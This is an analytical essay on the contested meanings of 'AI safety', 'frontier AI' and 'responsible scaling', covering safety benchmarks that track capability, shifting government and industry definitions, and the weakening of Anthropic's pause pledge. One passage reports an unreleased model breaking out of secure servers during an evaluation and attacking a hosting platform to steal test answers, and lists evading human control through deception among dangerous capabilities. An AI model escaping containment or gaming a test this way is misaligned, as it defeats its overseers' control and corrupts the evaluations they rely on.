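Fearnley and Habli also take their baseline from a different field. Haslam tracked how the meanings of words changed over time, whereas they largely compare engineering standards with what people in AI say. They acknowledge in a footnote that some of the change is a shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular. Some of what they call creep may therefore just be two groups using the same word for different things.

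### The case for a broad definition

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad meaning is right. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They compare this definition with one limited to catastrophes and another limited to the methods of safety engineering, and ask which best explains what unites the field and which would best help reduce harm.

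On the first question, they observe that most technical safety research uses existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. A definition of the field that included only one of these problems would hide their common cause.

On the second question, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. Only the community with the broad definition ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent. The other two rule out some projects before considering their merits.

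Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the obvious worry that "preventing harm" includes everything by arguing that it leaves out a lot of ethical work on AI, such as research on who may legitimately hold power, or on justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed. To readers who fear that research on catastrophes would lose out, they reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect that it does not.

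The second argument assumes a little too easily that people who adopt the broad definition will rank projects on merit. A company could accept the definition and still work first on whatever brings it bad press. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that the narrow definition would let a developer talk about distant catastrophes while it resists rules on present harms. Vaintrob had the opposite worry about the broad definition, that a company would say "safety" when it meant that its chatbot was not hateful. Both seem possible, because a company can misuse either definition as long as nobody can check its claims.

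### What safety benchmarks measure

People usually check with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. In 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's capability. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, shares its title with Scholl's post. The Center is part of the movement and organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

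They first wanted a single measure of general capability. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then used principal component analysis to find *PC₁*, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its row of *B* multiplied by those weights. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the models.

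Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low.

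| What the benchmark is supposed to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of AI on hard tasks | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | HarmBench, human jailbreaks | −31.4% |
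| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A developer could improve its score on any of these by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety. Sometimes the choice of formula alone caused this problem. For example, two common formulas measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Root mean square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1% with accuracy on a language test, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% because it also includes a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

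A property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit, but the developer's safety work may not have caused the improvement. The bottom row of the table also shows why a general rise in capability doesn't count as a general rise in safety.

Ren and colleagues blamed some of the mislabelling on public relations, but they also blamed the research community, which tends to count anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety work. Grant applicants also have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. The paper criticized the movement's theorists too, calling alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research.

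Those results describe models from 2024 and earlier. Later studies have found that safety benchmarks also often disagree with one another. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claimed to test. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of their own kind, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. Whether an AI judge marked the answers was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than their subject was. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several parts.

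One of their examples is a bias benchmark called BBQ. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for presenting one part of BBQ as a safety measure. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result that companies published with a new model.

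Tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, have a similar problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges which are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. The AgentHarm score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a task from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe.

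In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for dangers their makers had specified in advance. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (November 2026) still describes substantial disagreement among the tests. "Safety" has widened so much that two honest developers could publish safety scores that are almost unrelated.

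### The engineers' prior claim

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse both AI developers and organisations devoted to AI safety of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace the established methods and vocabulary of safety engineering with vague substitutes. If they are right, the AI safety movement can't complain that companies took the word "safety" from it, because the movement had already taken the word from safety engineering.

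Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on civilian nuclear power. Starr separated estimating a risk, which engineers could do, from deciding how much risk to accept, which in a democracy was up to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Engineers turn limits like this into targets for equipment. At the strictest of the four standard levels, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

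A "safety case" in this tradition is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Regulators can use it to decide whether to approve the system. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the same term for something that helps set the target for its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a limit set elsewhere. They have a similar objection to general benchmarks. Aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody tests "vehicles" in general. A model's score on a set of puzzles is therefore weak evidence of whether an army can rely on the model to choose targets.

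*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, so nobody can build it into a model alone. It concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. The podcast Computer Says Maybe, which interviewed Khlaaf for *Computer Says Kill*, criticizes the industry more harshly, calling it a circus that parades "sham" benchmarks.

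The accusation is strongest for terms such as "safety case", which had a settled meaning and gave regulators something to enforce. It is weaker for "safety" itself, an ordinary word that no profession owns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that engineering methods leave out some central research, such as theoretical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power. They also argue that traditional safety engineering has no precedent for AI systems that act on their own. Khlaaf and Myers West regard such dangers as speculative and impossible to verify, which the movement disputes. But under most of the newer uses of "safety", the developer decides how much danger is acceptable, and someone who takes extinction seriously can still accept Starr's principle that the people who build a dangerous machine should not make that decision.

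### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that success in AI would come from building things, including reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. They blame talk of alignment and speculative capabilities for separating the word "safety" from its history so thoroughly that a politician could treat safety and reliability as opposites.

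Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. In June, the American government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Krueger thinks that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Early safety work on language models made this easier because it had paid a lot of attention to racial and gender bias. The movement's 2015 strategy of broadening the term had made the fear of extinction more respectable. If Krueger is right, the strategy eventually backfired, because ten years later the broader meaning gave opponents an easy way to attack that fear.

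The British government said that the renamed institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as AI helping people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This excluded the social harms that Fearnley and Habli describe as horizontal creep. On paper, the institute moved closer to what the AI safety movement had wanted from the start, even as it dropped "safety" from its name. Researchers who had accepted the invitation to treat bias as a safety problem lost more from the change than people who worried about catastrophe did.

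The renaming made little difference to the engineers. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote their paper after it and still criticised the British institute for testing models' general capabilities instead of whether a particular system was safe for a particular job.

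## "Frontier AI": where the term came from and what it came to cover

In April 2023 the British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later grew into the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, two months before the summit at Bletchley Park. In October Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, complained that ministers had let the AI industry decide what the summit would be about. As evidence he pointed to the summit's central term, "frontier AI", which he said OpenAI had coined.

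Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich saw the exchange, looked for one and reported what she found in a 2023 blog post, *Frontier AI*, on Making Science Public.

The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", but it did list "frontier" as an adjective for pioneering research or technology, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. In Nexis, a news archive, Nerlich found the phrase from about 2018 onwards, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts to work on "frontier AI-related science issues". In April, CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading the way in frontier AI research such as deep learning. Scopus, an index of academic articles, had nine results for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest result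 for each was a 2019 article by Chinese researchers. One, on medicine, called for ethical guidelines. The other, on finance, counted expert systems as a frontier technology, though programmers had been building them for decades.

So OpenAI did not coin the phrase. These writers meant advanced AI, and none of them used it for a class of especially dangerous models. Translators usually render the Chinese word *qianyan*, a stock term for cutting-edge research, as "frontier", which may be why so many early examples come from China. News archives and journal indexes leave out most blog posts, policy drafts and company memos, so Nerlich's search can't show who first used the phrase as a warning. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the first proper definition came from a July 2023 paper, and OpenAI was heavily involved in that paper.

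### Models that could be dangerous

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, spreading personalised disinformation with little human effort, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

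The paper credits three of its 24 authors with significant work on the writing: Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that grew out of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Two more authors listed OpenAI among their affiliations, and another had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. The rest included people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Cohere's research lab, several universities and a law firm. OpenAI also published the paper on its website. Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase, but people from the industry did help to define it, alongside people from the AI safety movement.

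The most important word in the definition is "could". Anderljung and colleagues did not think any model then in use had capabilities this dangerous. But a developer has to choose tests and safeguards before it knows what a model can do, and some abilities appear late or unexpectedly. Language models had improved quite suddenly at modular arithmetic and at unscrambling words as developers made them bigger. Users had found that a model often solved problems better if they asked it to reason step by step. A company might therefore learn what its model could do only after releasing it, when it was too late to take it back. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and within a week people had posted copies online for anyone to download.

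Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators assume the next generation of leading models could be dangerous. They proposed initially identifying such models by how much computation went into training them. They mentioned a threshold of 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, which was perhaps more than any developer had used by then. They admitted that their definition was still too imprecise to use in a regulation.

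Their definition leaves out narrow systems, even deadly ones. Researchers once used a drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should cover tools like this, because it is much easier to hold people responsible for harms they intended or at least foresaw.

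Along with the definition, Anderljung and colleagues called for developers of frontier models to register with a regulator, report on their work and let outside experts examine their models. They also considered requiring developers to get a licence. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to provide enough protection.

### How danger dropped out of the definition

Twenty days after the paper appeared, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, best practices and information sharing. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defined frontier models as large machine learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition did not include danger. Read literally, it also covers only models that nobody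 has finished yet, since no existing model can exceed the most advanced existing ones. Yet the Forum invited companies that already "develop and deploy" frontier models to join.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* later defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify without having the best model, which the Forum intended because it wanted more members. The comparison can use either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, so the definition doesn't require a model to be dangerous.

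The Frontier Model Forum put the warning in its entry requirements instead. Its *Membership* requires each member to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release.

In Britain, the original definition lasted a little longer. In June 2023, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the taskforce's job as safety research on foundation models "while seizing the extraordinary opportunities they present". By September, the emphasis had shifted to danger. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason for its new name. Ministers repeated this in a statement to Parliament, the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The news site UKTN (2023)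 quoted the definition the government was using that day, which matched, word for word, one that Anderljung and two co-authors had published in a July blog post.

The movement was well represented on the taskforce. Paul Christiano joined its advisory board and David Krueger helped to plan its research. The Center for AI Safety became a partner, as did ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for catastrophic risks. But the taskforce also recruited Heidy Khlaaf, who later co-wrote the paper accusing the field of "safety revisionism", to lead a partnership on cybersecurity.

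By the end of October the UK government had changed its definition. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, described frontier AI as general-purpose models that are good at many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* used the same words. This wording is very close to the Forum's from July, but adds "match or" so that existing models count. The government said only that it had built on definitions from civil society and companies.

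In under eight weeks, the official definition no longer mentioned danger, but danger was still the government's stated reason for the summit. In the same introduction, the government said it had chosen these systems because they might pose risks of misuse, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack, and of loss of control over advanced systems.

The new definition remained in use. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition from the voluntary commitments that companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. It is nearly identical to the British one, except that it covers "models or systems".

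### From capability to computing power

A law needs a definition that a company can check itself against. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several attempts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model", its name for much the same thing. The main definition was still based on danger. The model had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it became good at them. The other definition, a temporary one for deciding which companies had to report to the government, covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological data.

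SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, started with the same computing threshold. An early version also covered any future model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold, however little computation it needed. This clause would have brought more models under the bill as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the clause and added a second condition that training cost more than $100 million, which could have reduced the number of models covered as computing became cheaper.

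SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The definition of a frontier model does not depend on what the model can do or whether it is dangerous.

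### One model under each definition

Suppose a company trains a model that beats all its rivals at translation, mathematics and law. Months of testing find no sign that it can help anyone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or that it can escape human control.

| Definition | What makes a model "frontier" | Is danger part of it? | Does this model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | It is highly capable and could be dangerous | Yes | Probably |
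| OpenAI and the Forum's other founders, July 2023 | It exceeds the most advanced existing models | No | Yes, while it is new |
| Frontier Model Forum, later version | It outperforms everything in wide use for at least 12 months | No | Yes, until a model at least as good has been in wide use for a year |
| UK taskforce, September 2023 | It is highly capable and could be dangerous | Yes | Probably |
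| UK summit, October 2023, and Seoul, 2024 | It matches or exceeds the most advanced models | No | Yes, until better models overtake it |
| SB 53, 2025 | Its training used more than 10²⁶ operations | No | Only if its training passed the limit, but then permanently |

The definitions that mention danger probably still include this model, even if its test results are clean. Nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything, and a customer might later fine-tune it in a way that brings out something the testers missed. In practice, a definition that covers any model that "could" be dangerous excludes hardly any leading model.

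The definitions differ much more over old models. Suppose somebody discovers, three years after a model's release, that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and by then a dozen better models are in wide use. Anderljung and colleagues would still call it a frontier model. It would no longer count as one under the Forum's definition or the Seoul one, even though it is more dangerous than anybody thought when it was new. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023), a guide for people who try to influence governments on extreme risks, pointed out this difference soon after the Forum's launch. It also warned that models behind the frontier could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that more people would have access to them.

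A company that announces a frontier model in the Forum's sense is claiming to be ahead of most of its competitors. If it used the term in the original sense, it would be telling its customers that the product might threaten public safety.

### Objections to the term

Some critics, including Gina Helfrich in her 2024 article *The harms of terminology*, argue that people should reject the term. Ravindran and colleagues summarise one such objection: "frontier AI" is hype about something hypothetical, and its focus on existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI already does.

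The complaint that frontier AI was hypothetical largely fitted the July 2023 definition, since the people who wrote it believed that no model in use was yet that dangerous. But a regulator who waited for proof of danger could never require tests before a release. The complaint is also weaker now. According to Wakefield's *Frontier Panic* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's secure servers during an internal evaluation in July 2026 and attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities included both offensive hacking and evading human control.

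The complaint about distraction is stronger. The British government decided that the summit would not focus on misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, which it said were better dealt with through other international processes and domestic policy. Stilgoe called the risks on the summit's agenda "mostly imaginary" and helped organise a discussion the day before about climate, policing, workers' rights and other subjects. Someone worried about biased software in job interviews had little to gain from a summit on frontier AI, because such software can discriminate without using an especially advanced model.

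It is less clear that, as Stilgoe believed, the industry was responsible. Confino (2023) suggested in the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the Frontier Model Forum might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum says it does no lobbying, though its members are free to do their own. It may not have needed to lobby over the definition, since the government ended up with nearly the same wording. But misuse and loss of control were the AI safety movement's priorities long before the Forum existed, and many of the taskforce's advisers and partners came from the movement. Stilgoe's complaint therefore applies better to the wording of the definition than to the choice of risks.

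Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, object to the metaphor. They argue that the idea of a frontier in American history gave settlers a "permission structure" for taking land and exploiting people. They compare AI companies that train models on copyrighted work without permission to gold miners who staked private claims on public land in the 1840s. They also mention the Kenyan workers whom OpenAI paid little more than a dollar an hour to process disturbing material. The comparison is a reasonable warning about how companies behave in a boom, but it is weak evidence that the word causes the behaviour, because companies would presumably want free training data whatever they called their models.

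### The case for a narrow category

The best argument for the term is that it lets a government regulate a handful of rich companies and leave everybody else alone. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, which meant that far more people could misuse a model than could build one, and only the builders were few enough for a regulator to supervise. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted to protect smaller open models, which they considered a public good because academics could use them to study the technology and hold developers to account.

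Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can verify it afterwards. Without a clear threshold, some companies would follow rules that did not apply to them and others would break the law by accident. But according to *Legal Considerations*, computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, someone may build a very capable model without reaching the threshold. The European Union's AI Act allows for this. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the European Commission can also add models below that threshold.

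SB 53's revenue threshold has a similar weakness. A start-up with plenty of investment and few customers could train a frontier model and avoid the heavier duties, even though its model would be no safer than a large company's. But the threshold counts against the suspicion of regulatory capture, because it places the most duties on the biggest companies. Those companies also can't change the law's definition by themselves, whereas the Forum was able to change its own.

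### Prestige or warning?

Wakefield, a geographer, thinks "frontier" changed from a term of prestige to a warning. On this account, a frontier model simply meant a cutting-edge one until safety advocates, companies and governments turned the frontier into a dangerous threshold that only experts should be allowed to approach. Wakefield dislikes the change and wants people to experiment freely with the most powerful models.

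This is a fair description of how governments use the term, since a company in California that builds a frontier model now has legal duties because of that label. But it doesn't fit the definitions well. Wakefield writes that being a frontier model means being dangerous as well as strategically important, yet a model can meet the Forum's definition, which Wakefield quotes in support, just by beating older models on ordinary benchmarks.

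The word "frontier" had flattering associations from the start, and people in the movement knew it. The 2023 guide said that the word tended to be well received in Washington, where it recalled John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a science funding bill called the Endless Frontier Act. It suggested that associations with discovery and innovation were part of the reason for the Forum's name, and warned that people who used the term might seem more sympathetic to industry than they were. Nerlich compared the word to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, because "frontier" can suggest either pioneering work or existential danger.

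The flattering sense of "frontier" is now stronger than the cautionary one. Ravindran and colleagues, who want India to build small, cheap models, argue that the "frontier of AI" could just as well be the smallest model that does the job. They would hardly want the word for their own approach if people mainly heard it as a warning about public safety.

Most of the definitions therefore now convey prestige instead of a warning, but the rules that use them still treat the models as dangerous. The movement got much of what it wanted from the term, a category of models on which governments can impose special duties. The movement also meant the word to be an admission that a model is dangerous. It no longer is one, so a company that is outside the Forum and not covered by laws like California's can call its model "frontier" purely as a boast.

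## "Responsible scaling": the pledge to pause and its removal

In September 2023, ARC Evals, the non-profit that tested models for catastrophic risks, proposed that developers of frontier models adopt responsible scaling policies, or RSPs. It had already been advising several organisations on these policies. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable by training them with more data and computing power. In an RSP, a developer sets out which capabilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would be too dangerous to keep scaling, or to keep a model in use, until those safeguards improve.

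The Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause that March, and no leading developer had paused. ARC Evals offered RSPs as a compromise between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. The two sides could disagree about how likely a catastrophe was, as long as they agreed on what evidence would justify stopping.

### Test, protect or stop

To address the fear that a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, a developer following ARC Evals' scheme first writes down a limit, meaning the test results that would show, or strongly suggest, that a model can give this help. It then lists the protections it would need before handling such a model. These might include filters that block dangerous answers, and security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.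 Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters.

The developer keeps testing as its models improve, to catch warning signs early. If a model goes past the limit before the protections are ready, the developer stops improving its models until the protections are in place, and handles the dangerous model with great care. Outsiders need a way to check that the developer is doing all this, and the developer should not be able to change the policy in a hurry or in secret.

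Many companies already tested their models. ARC Evals added a decision made before a particular product and its launch date were at stake. It also hoped voluntary policies would be a trial run for audits and regulation.

One early reader doubted that anyone could draw the limits in advance. The scheme seemed to depend on dangerous abilities appearing in roughly the order a person would learn them. If an AI system learned them in a different order, the warning signs might not come first.

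### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic adopted the first RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its explanation. Anthropic (2023) called it "a public commitment to a concrete framework" and limited it to catastrophic risks. The company modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic rated its models at the time ASL-2, because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave a would-be terrorist little more than a search engine could. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or would show some ability to act on its own. Anthropic left the definitions of the higher levels for later.

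Each level had its own safeguards, some to limit what users could do with a model and others to protect its weights. At ASL-3, security had to be good enough to stop thieves without government backing and to make theft expensive even for a state. Before training any model beyond ASL-3, Anthropic had to publish a definition of ASL-4 and tests for it, with its board's approval.

The company also had to test its models at least every three months and leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method.

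Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for the idea, described the company's commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic would pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

The pledge had one exception, which Williams and Freund quote in a footnote of *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when AI would help to stop a clearly bad actor whose scaling was so reckless that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

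### The dispute over the name

"Responsible scaling" both describes a policy and praises it. Siméon Campos, who was helping to write AI standards for European and international bodies, thought the praise was unearned and would mislead policymakers.

Campos's main objection, drawn from nuclear safety, was that Anthropic's policy set capability thresholds but no numerical limit on risk, so nobody could say how much risk remained when a model passed its tests. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, requires a reactor's design to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Campos also compared ARC Evals' scheme with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and found that the scheme had no systematic way of identifying risks. A developer could therefore pass every test and still miss a danger that the tests didn't cover.

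Campos wrote that if nobody could rule out a 1% chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system, "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name than "responsible scaling". Campos seriously proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments", which would open by stating that a company had adopted them on its own during a race and that governments should not turn them into public policy. Campos also called the emergency exception a "white knight clause" that killed the commitments. A company that believes it is the responsible one can usually justify using the exception by pointing to a rival it considers worse.

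Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center included ARC Evals at the time, defended the policies and thought a very good RSP might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. But he conceded that a private company that imposed a 1% risk of extinction on everyone would still not be behaving responsibly, and that it would be bad if the word "responsible" gave people a false sense of security.

Christiano was firm that RSPs were no substitute for regulation, because some companies would never adopt one, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. Christiano thought a lasting global pause that also covered the production of computing hardware would reduce the risk further but would be politically difficult. Christiano supported RSPs partly because they would give legislators working examples to copy, and said that making regulation harder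 would be a reason for significant reservations about them.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president, also defended RSPs. Hubinger argued that an RSP was a better kind of pause because it specified what a developer had to do before resuming. Karnofsky thought people with very different estimates of the risk could all support the policies. A critic replied to Christiano that RSPs would lead to regulatory capture, since companies would lobby governments to enforce a framework they had designed themselves.

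Christiano was right that legislators would copy the policies. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Christiano had also noticed a weakness in Anthropic's version, which the company could change whenever its board approved and it published the new text. Christiano would have preferred effective independent oversight.

### Other companies, other names

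In October 2023 OpenAI said it was writing its own version of a responsible scaling policy, which it called a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". It explained that it chose a different name because a model could become dramatically more capable without a significant increase in scale, for example through a better algorithm. This was a fair criticism of the word "scaling", but less so of Anthropic's policy, which measured effective compute and so already counted better algorithms.

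OpenAI renamed the document the Preparedness Framework, after its new Preparedness team, and published it in December. The framework had a familiar structure, in which OpenAI scored its models from low to critical in several areas of danger. The company would release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and keep developing only those that scored high or lower.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, and that month sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish similar frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have done so. Meta has a Frontier AI Framework, Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework, and the coding start-up Magic an AGI Readiness Policy. None of the 11 kept the phrase "responsible scaling". Several chose "frontier" instead, which does not describe the company as responsible.

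Companies adopted the term "AI safety", and its meaning widened. With "responsible scaling", they adopted the structure but not the term. That is better for the safety movement in one respect, because thresholds and safeguards matter more than a name. But a structure can also lose its most important part, which for ARC Evals was the promise to pause.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework, adding a clause allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

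Anthropic had already broadened its own exception by then. Under version 2 of the RSP, published in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The first version had required the other developer to be a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The new exception applied even if the other developer had not released anything, so in that respect it was looser than the one OpenAI wrote six months later. Anthropic promised to press the American government to regulate in such a case.

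Each of these clauses is easy to defend on its own, because a company that stops while a more careless one carries on may achieve little. But if every developer has a similar clause, one careless company can release all the others from their promises, even if it never had a safety framework itself.

### Three versions of one promise

Version 2 still contained the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, repeats these words. By then, if Anthropic could not immediately put in place the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, it could use other measures to reduce the risk in the meantime.

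| | Version 1 (September 2023) | Version 2 (October 2024) | Version 3 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause commitment** | Anthropic pauses scaling or delays a model whenever it cannot meet the safeguards for the next level. | Anthropic does not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. | Anthropic makes no general pledge. It promises delays only if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards and it does not. |
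| **Exception for competitors** | It applies only in an "extreme emergency". | It applies if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards. | Anthropic no longer needs one, because the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the whole industry. |
| **Future security** | Anthropic must define ASL-4 before it trains models beyond ASL-3. Early guidance includes protection against determined states. | If AI dramatically speeds up AI progress, Anthropic needs at least ASL-4 security, which protects weights against states. | Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 security. Protection against states is a recommendation to the industry. |
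| **Reporting** | Anthropic tests at least every three months and publishes changes to the policy. | Anthropic writes reports on capabilities and safeguards, and publishes the main findings. | Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals. Outsiders must review some reports. |

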